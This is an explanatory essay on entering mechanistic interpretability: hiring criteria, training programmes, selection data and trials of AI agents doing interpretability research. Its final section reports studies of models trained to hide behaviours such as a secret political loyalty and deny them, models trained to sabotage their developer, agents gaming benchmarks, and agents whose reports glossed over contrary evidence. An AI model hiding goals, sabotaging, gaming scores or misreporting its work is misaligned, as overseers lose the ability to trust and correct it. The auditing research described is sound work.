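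Contributing to open-source projects fills a gap in Nanda's programme for beginners. Someone who spends a month on exercises and another on short projects writes nearly all her code in notebooks that nobody else will use. She quickly learns whether the code runs, but not whether someone else could maintain it. Open-source maintainers read a contribution before accepting it and explain what is wrong with it. Nanda says he has no great advice on learning this kind of engineering, apart from working in larger codebases and programming with someone more experienced.

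Zimmerman told engineers in April 2025 that they usually need to learn machine learning and adjust to basic science, but Anthropic required no research experience in its 2026 advertisement. It may now expect engineers to learn these things after they join, or it may need some engineers who never do research.

### Other employers

Google DeepMind was also recruiting for a new applied interpretability subteam around the time it scaled back its SAE research. Its ideal candidate had experience in machine learning engineering and had done some interpretability research on language models. New members would spend about half their time on original research and half on applying existing methods. The team warned applicants that they would have much less freedom than in a typical PhD and that some of the engineering would be tedious. It also intended to drop any problem on which methods using a model's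 internals did no better than a simple alternative, such as rewriting the prompt.

OpenAI combines the two roles in its *Researcher, Interpretability* job, advertised in June 2026. The researcher would publish work on techniques and build infrastructure for studying models' internals. The ideal applicant has a PhD or research experience in computer science, machine learning or a related field, at least two years of research engineering, and experience in AI safety, mechanistic interpretability or "spiritually related disciplines". Anthropic's scientist could come from any science, but OpenAI counts more kinds of work towards the interpretability experience it asks for.

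Goodfire, an interpretability research company, puts even less weight on experience in the field. In April 2026, its Research Scientist role required a PhD or equivalent experience in a quantitative subject, at least two years of relevant experience, fluency in Python and a library such as PyTorch, and good writing. Familiarity with interpretability was preferred but not required. For a fixed-term fellowship in November 2025, Goodfire wanted people who had completed structured research projects from start to finish and could carry out a well-defined plan. It offered fellows mentoring and a chance to co-author published work, but did not guarantee a permanent job.

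In June 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, advertised for a *Research Engineer* to train "interpretability assistants", models that learn to predict another model's behaviour from its activations. The requirements include experience with fine-tuning language models, designing architectures and creating evaluations. The engineer would have to scale this work to models with a trillion parameters. At two bytes each, those parameters alone would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Transluce offered $250,000 to $500,000 a year.

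The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, needs people to look for misalignment that doesn't show in a model's behaviour. Its May 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, lists methods including probes, SAEs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Staff may also review the safety arguments that AI companies make for their models, and this largely involves questioning other people's explanations.

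### The four skills in the advertisements

Advertisements rarely name the four skills directly, so the table gives the nearest thing each employer mentioned.

| Employer and job | Linear algebra | Fast exploratory coding | Hypotheses from messy evidence | Doubting explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scientist | Not named | Quick experiments on toy models | Comfort with messy experimental science | Robust experiments, writing up null results |
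| Anthropic, engineer | Only through steering vectors | Tools that let researchers experiment rapidly | Comfort with ambiguity | Questioning assumptions |
| Google DeepMind, applied | Only through probes | Machine learning engineering | Hands-on interpretability research | Rigorous comparison with simple methods |
| OpenAI, researcher | "Quantitative reasoning" | Python and two years of research engineering | Background in the research process | Not named |
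| Goodfire, scientist | Quantitative PhD or equivalent | Prototyping in Python | Original research | Only in a general value of self-criticism |
| Transluce, engineer | Only through work on activations | Strong programming | Experimental design | Creating evaluations |
| AISI, either role | Only through probes and SAEs | Building research tools | Finding misalignment that behaviour hides | Reviewing companies' safety claims |

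Nanda ranks linear algebra far above other mathematics, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire don't mention it by name. They probably take it for granted, since someone with a physics PhD already knows it and an interviewer can check quickly. The omission is therefore poor evidence that beginners can skip it.

Coding appears in every row, but it isn't always the same skill. A researcher who can produce a new plot every few minutes may never have designed software that other people depend on. Anthropic's engineers build the software that makes those quick plots possible, which takes different experience.

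Employers are least explicit about wanting doubt. OpenAI doesn't name it, and Anthropic only implies it in its advertisement for scientists, by favouring robust experiments and null results. One possible reason is that asking for sceptical people would filter out few applicants, since most consider themselves sceptical. Employers can more easily verify that an applicant has spent five years building software.

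### What hiring managers look for

Nanda, who hires researchers at Google DeepMind, says hiring is uncertain because managers know little about each applicant and every applicant tries to look like a perfect fit. Managers therefore rely on evidence that is hard to fake, and the best evidence is good public research. If an applicant's record is strong enough, he says, interviewers may only check for warning signs and confirm that she can write code and run experiments.

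His own criteria start with research skills: completed projects, good ideas, well-designed experiments and knowledge of the field. He also looks for productivity and conscientiousness, which he finds very hard to judge in an interview, so he values references from people he trusts. He lists scepticism separately, especially towards one's own results. This is much more explicit than anything in the companies' advertisements.

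Nanda divides engineering skill into two kinds. The first, which every applicant needs, is working fluently in a notebook and writing experiment code fast and well. The second, deep engineering, is finding one's way around a large codebase, writing code that others can maintain and designing complex software. Deep engineering matters much more inside a large company than for an academic or an independent researcher. Nanda says a lack of strong engineering skills is one of the most common reasons his team turns down researchers who otherwise seem promising.

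Nanda's remark is the clearest available statement of why applicants are rejected, but it covers only people whose research had already impressed the team. He gives no figures, so as an illustration, suppose that 100 people apply, 80 lack a convincing research record, and 10 of the other 20 are weak engineers. Engineering would then be the main reason for rejecting promising researchers, even though eight times as many people were rejected for their research. A beginner who read his remark and spent a year on software engineering before trying any research would still lack a convincing research record.

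### What advertisements leave out

Job advertisements don't show how much each listed qualification counts. In April 2026, Anthropic asked engineers for 5 to 10 or more years of experience, but also said the number depends on the level of the job. An applicant with four years of excellent experience can't tell whether she would be rejected or hired at a lower level. Anthropic gives a rare hint on its application form, where it asks why the applicant wants to work there and says it values the answer highly.

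An employer's wording can also stay the same for reasons unrelated to what a team needs. Between April 2024 and March 2026, Anthropic's researchers trained SAEs on much larger models, built attribution graphs and began to take part in safety audits, but Anthropic kept the same wording for what it looks for in scientists. The old list may still be right, or nobody may have got round to updating it. Anthropic's rules on using AI in applications changed within a year. In June 2025, it asked applicants not to use AI assistants on their applications. By spring 2026, it was looking for people who "collaborate thoughtfully with Claude" and referred them to guidelines on using AI when applying.

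It is even harder to find out who gets the jobs. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah and his colleagues said they had hired 10 people in 2023 and estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on their team. They didn't say how many of the ten had a PhD, had published on interpretability or already knew somebody at the company. Two months later, Anthropic listed six backgrounds among the team's 18 members, including biology and neuroscience, but didn't say how many people came from each. Thirteen could have been software engineers, with one person from each of the other five fields.

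The varied backgrounds are also weak evidence about beginners. An astronomer who moves into interpretability is new to the field but has years of practice at drawing conclusions from noisy data. Anthropic's two advertisements suit someone like her, or an experienced software engineer, better than a recent graduate who has a few good projects but no publications or long career in software.

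## Why newcomers find the field open, and how far they get

Nanda calls mechanistic interpretability "an unusually easy field to learn about on your own", yet a recent graduate with a few good projects may fit neither of Anthropic's job advertisements. To get from learning about the field to working in it, a newcomer has to run an experiment, produce a sound result, and hold a job. Most of the usual reasons for calling the field open concern the first step.

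### What a first project costs

Nanda says beginners don't need much computing power. A model with nine billion parameters, about the largest he suggests for TransformerLens, takes up 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Rental prices vary, but at $2 an hour, a five-day project with six hours of use a day would cost $60, and four weeks of such projects would cost $240. The $20 monthly AI subscription that Nanda recommends would bring the total to $260. A beginner who keeps to GPT-2 Small can work for free in Google Colab, an online notebook service, although Nanda finds Colab too constraining for long-term use.

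Her time costs far more than her computing. MATS pays trainees $6,400 a month for its winter 2027 round. At that rate, a month of basics and a month of short projects are worth $12,800, about fifty times her computing bill. Someone with savings or a flexible job can afford that, but many people can't. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course for skilled people who can't leave their work, studies or families for a full-time fellowship abroad.

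Computing also gets expensive as projects grow. At the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues needed, training one ordinary SAE and three restricted versions would take 48 hours and cost $96 at the same assumed price. Running the comparison from five random starting points would cost $480. MATS offered its summer 2026 trainees $12,000 of computing for 12 weeks. By autumn it was offering $8,000 a month, and for winter 2027 it promises up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, enough to rent eleven processors day and night at $2 an hour each. These budgets cover all kinds of technical safety research, so they don't show how much interpretability needs, but a beginner's $260 project is unlikely to resemble what she would do in a funded programme.

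### Learning alone, and enjoying it

The best evidence that people can learn interpretability quickly comes from ARENA, which teaches its tutorials in person and also publishes them free online. Its eighth course, held in London in May and June 2026, spent one of its five weeks on transformers and interpretability. At the end, participants estimated that they would have needed 2.4 weeks to learn that week's material equally well on their own, compared with 3.3 weeks for the week on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it). This fits Nanda's claim that interpretability suits self-study, at least compared with reinforcement learning.

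The estimates are guesses by people whom ARENA had chosen partly for their Python skills. They also cover only what participants learned, which wasn't always the whole syllabus. Some said that they and others got only about halfway through the interpretability material. Participants in the two previous courses had estimated 3.5 and 3.2 weeks. Better AI tutors or a more academic intake might explain the drop in the estimates.

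People don't always work through free material. One participant said the course hadn't taught the material much faster than studying alone would have, but "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". A beginner who has stalled alone on the tutorials may need a study partner and a deadline more than another tutorial.

Short feedback loops also help with motivation, because the effects are easy to see. Within an afternoon, a learner can add a vector to GPT-2 and see its text become happier, or find the diagonal stripe that reveals an induction head. Interpretability was the most popular week of ARENA's summer 2026 course, with 9 of the 26 participants choosing it as their favourite, but reinforcement learning was close behind with 8. Participants rated their enjoyment of the whole course at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 8.9 in autumn 2025 and 9.7 at the start of 2026. These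 ratings are weak evidence of how a typical beginner would feel, because people who have won a place on a competitive course and travelled to London for it are likely to enjoy it.

### A young literature and its fads

Mechanistic interpretability is a young field, so newcomers have less to read before they reach open questions. Nanda adds that 99% of machine learning researchers neglect it, meaning that they care whether a model performs well and seldom ask why. Newcomers can therefore reach an unanswered question in months, but they also have to check natural language processing papers that predate the field to be sure nobody has already answered it.

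She also has to check whether researchers have already lost interest in a topic. Nanda warns newcomers about fads, lines of research that are popular for a year or so and make some progress, then run into limits and lose their followers. Newcomers who catch up by reading published papers can't easily tell when a fad has ended, and Nanda often meets some who are working on subjects he considers finished.

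The small refinements to SAEs are his most recent example. He co-wrote some of the papers proposing them, and thinks they made sense when it still seemed possible that SAEs would transform the field.

Fads and easy entry are connected because newcomers can most easily copy a method that has public code, a standard dataset and a dozen earlier papers to imitate. By the time a method has all these, others have made most of the discoveries it allows. Applying it to a new model is good practice, but the resulting paper will probably be shallow. Some newer subjects are harder to enter. For example, he advises beginners not to train cross-layer transcoders, the networks Anthropic used to build its attribution graphs, because training them takes too much computing power.

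### Credit without a degree

Nanda has no PhD and thinks his career would have gone much worse if he had tried to get one. He says people care about good public research whether it comes from a prestigious doctoral programme or an unknown independent researcher. A blog post counts as public research, and he thinks beginners overestimate how good a project has to be before it is worth turning into a paper. MATS says it welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they show strong reasoning and research potential.

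Although applications are "open to all backgrounds", the people who win places often have credentials. Twelve of the 26 who finished ARENA's summer 2026 course held or were pursuing doctorates, in subjects as distant as epidemiology and particle physics. Eight came from jobs or fellowships in AI safety. ARENA says it isn't "a true entry-level AI safety programme". These figures don't prove that selectors prefer degrees, since doctoral students may apply more often or do better on the coding test.

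### Nanda's MATS stream

Nanda's stream is the clearest case of selecting applicants on research before credentials. Applicants spend 12 to 20 hours researching an interpretability problem of their choice, and get up to two more hours to write a summary. Ideally, Nanda learns something new from an application that states a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the analysis clearly. The task is to produce a sound result on a small scale, so the applicants he picks can already do part of what the programme teaches.

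The summer 2026 round again had about 32 places online and eight in person. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the application deadline as 23 December 2025. The online phase was to run from 2 February to 6 March and the in-person phase from 1 June to 21 August, so a scholar who completed both would finish about eight months after applying. In the previous round, the online phase began with three part-time weeks of preparation and ended with a two-week project in pairs, and Nanda based his final choice largely on that project.

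Nanda reports that five of his eight scholars in the mid-2025 round had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability and were doing very well halfway through, and that all his recent scholars have published a paper as joint first authors at a leading machine learning conference. This is good evidence that people don't need experience in the field to publish in it within months. But newcomers to interpretability may have years of research experience in another subject, and Nanda's past scholars include professors and start-up founders as well as undergraduates. All five had also been selected over most of the other applicants twice.

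Publication is a weaker sign of soundness. Conference reviewers rarely rerun experiments, and Nanda warns that their decisions are very noisy. His scholars also have an experienced mentor who checks their results for flaws every week, so their papers may be sounder than those of newcomers who work alone.

About 24 people leave Nanda's stream each round without one of the eight places in its last phase, and a fair number of them still produce research. In the mid-2025 round, Nanda helped eight to ten of them write papers based on their two-week projects, and five found other MATS mentors. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now leads an applied interpretability team at Google DeepMind, would also interview people from that summer's online phase whom Nanda couldn't take.

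### How many people get in

Nanda doesn't say how many people apply to him, but ARENA's figures show how strong the competition is. ARENA received 571 applications for its summer 2026 course, up from about 370 for the previous one. It reports 30 offers in one place and 35 selected participants in another. The figure of 35 matches its other numbers, since eight of those selected couldn't attend for personal reasons and 27 started. About 6% of applicants were therefore selected, and 26 people, fewer than 5% of applicants, finished.

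MATS is about as selective. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS (2026) application data, hosted outside the organisation's own website, about 2,200 people applied for the summer and 120 (5%) got offers. That rate exaggerates the difficulty for a well-prepared applicant, because one in five of the roughly 600 people who reached the mentor-ranking stage got an offer.

In the same analysis, mentors running experimental interpretability projects put heavy weight on mathematics and research skill, while those working on controlling or supervising AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills. The interpretability mentors' emphasis on mathematics supports Nanda's advice to learn linear algebra before any other mathematics, although the analysis leaves out his own stream because he selects separately. Their priorities differ from those he describes in hiring at Google DeepMind,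 where promising researchers often miss out on jobs because their engineering is weak, so a trainee can meet the programme's selection criteria and still lack a skill that the next employer wants.

### Training, selection or luck

Programmes publish encouraging figures about their graduates. MATS says 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but doesn't explain on its application page how it counted them.

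*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports an older survey, answered by 72 alumni of the first four programmes, 46% of the total. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment work, but only 49% had a job or internship in it, and the other 29% were researching independently. MATS lists three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities, two of them on teams that train Anthropic's models.

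The 72 people who replied were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 alumni, and 78% of those who replied is 56 people. The share of all alumni who worked in alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 did, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true share is probably below 78%.

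Even a complete survey wouldn't show what the programme contributed. Suppose 75 of 100 graduates work in the field. If 60 of them would have got there without the programme, it made the difference for 15. In ARENA's 2026 figures, for example, six of 26 participants had full-time safety jobs by the end of the course, but all six had accepted or secured them before it started. Another six were in the middle of hiring processes, two of which had come about through being at ARENA. Those two are the only participants whose job prospects the report links directly to the course.

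Self-ratings have a similar weakness. The ARENA participants rated their skill in mechanistic interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.4 after it. They probably learned a lot in a week. But someone who has just done her first circuit analysis in guided exercises can't know how she would do on a problem without a solution sheet. The ratings are therefore better evidence for the first threshold than for the second.

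Selection can also hide the value of a skill. In three rounds of MATS, according to the unsigned analysis, applicants' scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. Coding could still matter. If a programme admits anyone whose marks for coding and research, each out of 10, add up to at least 15, an admitted applicant with 6 for coding must have at least 9 for research, while one with 10 for coding needs only 5. Among the people admitted, weaker coders therefore tend to be better researchers, so coding marks may not predict mentors' ratings even if both skills matter equally.

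All the information in the applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the round. The rest could come from abilities that applications don't reveal, the match between trainee and mentor, the project, or luck. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* makes the same point about papers, which also depend on the mentor, the project and the work the trainee finds afterwards.

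When MATS asked its alumni what had helped them, 32 credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. The unsigned analysis of the survey data concludes that contacts and credentials mattered more than skills, although skills were the most common single answer. The 123 respondents were volunteers, and the analysis warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. People are also poor judges of what would have happened to them without the program.

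Programmes could get better evidence by holding a lottery among borderline applicants. MATS had about 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list, so it could draw lots for its last 20 places among 40 people whom mentors found equally promising. If 75% of those admitted and 50% of those turned away later worked in the field, the difference of 25 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 29, so a single round would prove little. Six rounds would reduce the margin to about 12 and take two years, since MATS now runs three rounds a year.

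### Crowding and scarce mentors

AI safety hasn't grown as fast as interest in it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers that year, 600 of them in technical research, up from 400 and 300 in 2022. MATS had twice as many applicants for its summer 2026 round alone as the field had workers in 2025. If MATS filled 120 places three times a year, it would train 360 people annually, while the field grew by about 230 a year between 2022 and 2025.

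These totals are rough. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the author acknowledges guessing what fraction of some organisations' staff work on safety, and a reader suspects a large undercount. Growth may also have sped up since. The alumni surveys so far haven't shown large numbers of graduates failing to find work, but they mostly cover people who trained when the rounds were smaller.

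It is harder to say how many of these people study interpretability. *Other interpretability*, part of a review of AI safety research, counts 30 to 60 full-time researchers whose work doesn't fit the review's other interpretability headings, so the total must be higher. The subject was once so popular at MATS that the organisers, in their retrospective on the winter of 2023–24, announced a move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". At ARENA in 2026, one participant asked whether the course should spend less time on the subject now that companies' priorities had changed.

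Nanda tells people who want to make AI safer to consider other subjects, including AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from an AI system even if it is trying to cause harm, and scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check. He thinks both are neglected compared with mechanistic interpretability. His view carries some weight because he recruits for interpretability and has no obvious reason to send people away. It is consistent with his claim that 99% of machine learning researchers neglect interpretability, because there he is comparing interpretability with the rest of machine learning rather than with other safety research.

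Crowding matters most to people who choose a subject for the good they can do in it, since an extra person adds less where many already work. People who are much better at interpretability than at anything else, or who want to study it out of curiosity, have less reason to switch fields. Extra people can also help by doing replications when a field has too few, but mentors and employers tend to reward new findings.

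Mentors are the tightest limit on training. Nanda's eight scholars work in pairs, and he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, six hours in total. If he kept all 32 people from the online phase, the meetings would take 24 hours a week, on top of running a team at Google DeepMind. MATS took only 77 trainees for the winter of 2024–25 because it recruited fewer extra mentors and scholars than it had hoped. By the summer of 2026 it expected 100 mentors for 120 trainees, so it has found more mentors, but most evidently take only one or two people each.

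### From a paper to a job

Employers are also short of experienced people. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. Many organisations had money to hire but too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they looked for people who needed little supervision from the start. MATS presents these findings as impressions, and it has an interest in concluding that preparation matters because it is funded to prepare people for these jobs. The interviews also covered policy work and other technical subjects, so the findings may not fully apply to interpretability teams.

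The employers put most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they trusted, and less on publications. They gave little weight to generic academic references because, as one employer put it, every professor calls their students brilliant. A beginner can learn from free tutorials and publish without a degree, but she can't get a trusted recommendation without working with other people. This is an important reason why programmes such as MATS lead to jobs, whatever they teach, and it gives newcomers a reason to find collaborators early.

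The typical scholar in Nanda's stream publishes at a top conference, but even with those advantages, far fewer go on to do interpretability research at a leading AI company. When he advertised in 2025, he had mentored about 50 junior researchers, and seven were doing so. Two more led research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. Others were probably still studying, had only just finished, or had chosen academic or non-profit work, so the share who wanted a job at a leading company and couldn't get one may be small.

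The organisations now mostly want people who can run experiments quickly on an established research agenda, which suits newcomers who have practised this. Most of the technical organisations expect people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, partly because AI systems will do more of the routine experiments. Employers already find research taste the hardest quality to hire for. Some told MATS that three months is too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision.

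Nanda advises newcomers to extend a published paper or borrow a mentor's idea, which suits people who have never run an experiment. But such a project gives little evidence of whether newcomers can find their own ideas, so they need to have chosen and directed at least one project themselves before applying for research jobs.

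## Which of these skills AI agents can now supply

Employers expect AI systems to take over more routine experiments, and research groups have begun to measure how well they do interpretability work. Most trials test agents, which are language models that can choose experiments, run them with code and other tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Before 2025, researchers mostly used language models for a single fixed step, such as labelling a neuron from the passages that activated it.

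### Trials since 2025

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten agents on 20 concepts, such as cats, Portuguese text and property listings. For each concept, an agent had to find the best-matching feature in an SAE for Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The agent wrote its own test sentences, saw which of the SAE's 131,072 features they activated, and submitted one feature.

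Tan and colleagues compared each submission with a reference feature that people had chosen. They measured how cleanly the feature separates texts with the concept from similar texts without it, such as English sentences about Portugal. They also measured how much more the model's answers express the concept when someone steers with the feature than without steering or with a random direction. The third measure uses the feature's average position, $r$, when the SAE's entries are sorted by how strongly texts with the concept activate them:

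$$\text{rank score} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{reference}}}{r_{\text{submitted}} + r_{\text{reference}}}$$

A feature three times as far down the list as the reference scores 50.

Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, had the best overall score, 65.8, compared with 85.6 for the reference features. The best agents came close to the reference features on separating texts (92.9 against 98.9) but not on steering (31.5 against 57.8).

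The steering comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage. Their search tool returned only activations and ranks, so they had to choose a feature before they could try steering with it, while some of the reference features came from public presets for steering. The rank score can also penalise a good answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a Portuguese feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference, 88.8 against 85.0. But its activations were weak, so it ranked about 49 times as far down the list and scored 64 points overall against the reference's 95. Someone who only wanted the model to answer in Portuguese could have used either feature. Nobody timed a person on the same search, so the trial doesn't show how a typical researcher would have done.

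Agents have also been tested on safety research outside interpretability. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents retrain small models to reduce one fault at a time, such as deception or flattery. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison is uneven in the agents' favour, because their figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, while the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct contest. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Both studies show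 how well agents do when they can score every attempt automatically.

In June 2026, Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested agents on 84 small transformers with known algorithms (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*). The agent receives a circuit and some inputs and outputs, and has to explain what each component does. One transformer computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its first MLP marks each "x", and a later attention head averages the marks.

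The best agent chose the right label out of five for 79% of the components. Giving every component the most common label would score 44%. Another agent correctly described the whole network's task in 83% of cases. Agents did worse at describing individual components in words, where the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. People helped grade the answers, but nobody attempted the task by hand for comparison.

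Two trials from March 2026 allow a more direct comparison with human researchers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent explain six circuits that researchers had already published, and its explanations seemed competitive with the published ones. But its model, Claude Opus 4.1, could recite from memory the attention heads in GPT-2 Small's circuit for choosing the right name, and their functions. Khan and colleagues left that circuit out for this reason.

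In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the auditing game that human teams had played. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model to have hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to deny them. An agent that could only chat with the model found the behaviour in about 37% of attempts. With the best tools, it succeeded just over half the time. The scoring was lenient, since the agent could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

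An agent can also work alongside a person. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026) reported that a human auditor working with an agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs hadn't learned to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

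In the oldest of these trials, from July 2025, Marks and colleagues (2025) tried agents on the original auditing game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, while three of the four human teams found it.

### Linear algebra and code

None of these trials tests linear algebra by itself. The search tool in *SAEScientist-Bench* does the arithmetic, and Khan and colleagues gave their agents ready-made functions for patching and ablation. Many of the agents' errors still involved handling vectors and matrices, such as using arrays of the wrong shape or miscounting positions after the special token that starts a text. These mistakes usually stop the program. The trials don't show whether an agent would notice that a cosine of 0.3 is unremarkable, or that a probe's weights point in a different direction from the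 concept. A researcher needs to be able to judge this herself to check the agent's work.

The trials do give figures for coding. Khan and colleagues measured several steps of the work separately:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness of the planned test, from 0 to 2 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% |
| Components labelled correctly | 74% | 79% | 76% |
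| Components explained correctly in a real model | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but often failed to run them. The 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably overstates how much of its code was correct, because a program that patches the wrong token also runs without an error.

Of these skills, agents have taken over fast exploratory coding the most. In September 2025, Nanda wrote that his MATS scholars from six months earlier had been strikingly better than those from twelve months earlier, and attributed "a good chunk" of this to better language models. This is one mentor's impression, and he selects the scholars himself, so better selection or teaching could explain some of the improvement. He thinks it is a mistake not to use language models as a core part of coding.

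He distinguished between tools by how easily the researcher can read the code. He recommended Cursor, an editor with AI built in. He called Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs whole programs, tempting but bad for learning, and suggested it for throwaway work and first drafts. If a draft had many bugs, he would read the code or start again. The models have changed a lot in the year since, but the reason for his advice still holds: a researcher who hasn't read the code can't know which experiment she ran.

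For the same reason, he advises rewriting key AI-written experiments by hand before publishing. If the two versions give different numbers, at least one has a bug. Having another language model do the rewrite would be quicker but a weaker check, since both models might use the same wrong chat format.

Nanda expects deep engineering to be much harder to automate than writing a quick experiment. Anthropic's hiring offers some support for this, since it asks interpretability engineers for at least five years of software experience even though agents can already write short experiments. But the job advertisement doesn't specify which parts of the work agents do, and employers can be slow to change their requirements.

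### Forming hypotheses

Agents form good hypotheses when the evidence is clean. In a sample of 17 components from the small transformers, human raters gave the three stronger models an average of 1.94 out of 2 for how well their hypotheses followed from what they had observed. Qwen-3-Coder, a smaller open model, scored 1.41. It often started from a valid observation and added unsupported details.

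It is less clear how much agents gain from choosing their own experiments. Haklay and colleagues also gave Claude a fixed set of results to interpret in a single pass, and it did about as well as the agent, which had averaged 14 tool calls per component. Both might have done well from memory, so the researchers repeated the test on the name-choosing circuit, mixing the true results with a gradually increasing share of randomly rearranged ones. Accuracy fell sharply once that share passed 70%, so Claude was using the evidence. Below 70%, accuracy barely changed, either because Claude could still interpret the results despite the noise or because it already knew the answer.

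Hidden behaviours are much messier, and agents investigating them often fail to get from evidence to the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool's output often contained enough information to identify the behaviour, but the agent still failed to do so. Some agents used a helpful tool five or ten times, then went back to ordinary conversation. Others followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and took it for an incidental quirk.

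Interpretability tools helped mainly on the easier models, but in one case they made a large difference. One group of models argued subtly against AI regulation, and an agent limited to conversation never discovered this. Another agent saw a list of the SAE features most active on 50 ordinary prompts, which included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". It guessed that the model had unusual opinions about regulation and confirmed this with further questions. As in the human auditing game, the SAE was useful for deciding what to investigate.

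Agents also tend to fixate on an early hypothesis. Marks and colleagues reduced this problem by running many agents in parallel and combining their findings, which raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. The extra attempts alone could explain this gain. If four agents each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 43% of the time ($1 - 0.87^4 = 0.43$), though someone would still have to recognise which agent was right.

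The August study is evidence that agents need little help with ideas once they have a score to optimise. Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had chosen the faults to fix and the benchmarks that measured them. Agents that optimised a single benchmark found methods that didn't generalise, so how useful the agents' work was depended on the choice of benchmarks. Interpretability researchers often don't have a score like this.

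### Doubting explanations

Agents can test their own hypotheses well on one task and poorly on the next. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was searching for a "cat" feature, it found a candidate that was active on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which also activated the feature, so it concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and rejected it. When the same model was looking for a Portuguese feature, it ran the right control by comparing a candidate's activation on a Portuguese sentence with its activation on the English translation. The activation was higher on the English (4.50 against 3.81), but the model submitted the feature anyway. Steering with the feature produced no Portuguese.

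Another model, GLM-5.2, was searching for a clinical symptoms feature. The feature it chose had an activation of 70 on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, and the model dismissed this as negligible in its report. A researcher who read only the report would have accepted the feature.

Agents often skip testing their hypotheses unless explicitly told to. Khan and colleagues compared their agent, which had to test each hypothesis by intervening on the network, with Claude Code, which could choose its own methods. Claude Code intervened in only 15 of 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. Yet it identified the network's overall task as often as the stricter agent, 77% of the time, so checking only its answers would not have revealed the difference.

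Skipping the test is riskier on real models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on the small transformers, but when Khan and colleagues gave it a ten-component circuit that a Llama model uses to add three numbers, it explained only one component correctly. It often treated a component as causal because the logit lens showed the answer there, but intervening on some of those components made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified which components were redundant.

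Researchers can instead build scepticism into the set-up. Chen and colleagues made each agent write up its method before seeing any results, so that it couldn't change its account to fit them. A second model read the code to check that it matched the write-up and used no test data. The researchers also kept the final benchmark hidden from the agents. These precautions work because the people who designed them knew in advance what cheating would look like. On a smaller scale, Nanda suggests telling a language model that a friend wrote one's argument and asking the model to attack it, since models tend to flatter their users. He doubts that this will work but thinks it might help.

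Agents can also expose human mistakes. Haklay and colleagues' agent disagreed with a published claim that a certain attention head attends to the previous token. The researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

When agents can produce explanations quickly, checking them becomes the slow part. If an agent explains 100 components overnight and gets 79 right, a researcher who needs half an hour to test each explanation would take 50 hours to check them all. If she tests 20 at random, she will find about four errors and can roughly estimate the error rate, but about 17 wrong explanations will remain among the 80 she didn't test. Choosing which explanations to test, and designing tests that wrong ones would fail, therefore matter more than they did when producing an explanation took weeks.

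### Whether agents help or replace beginners

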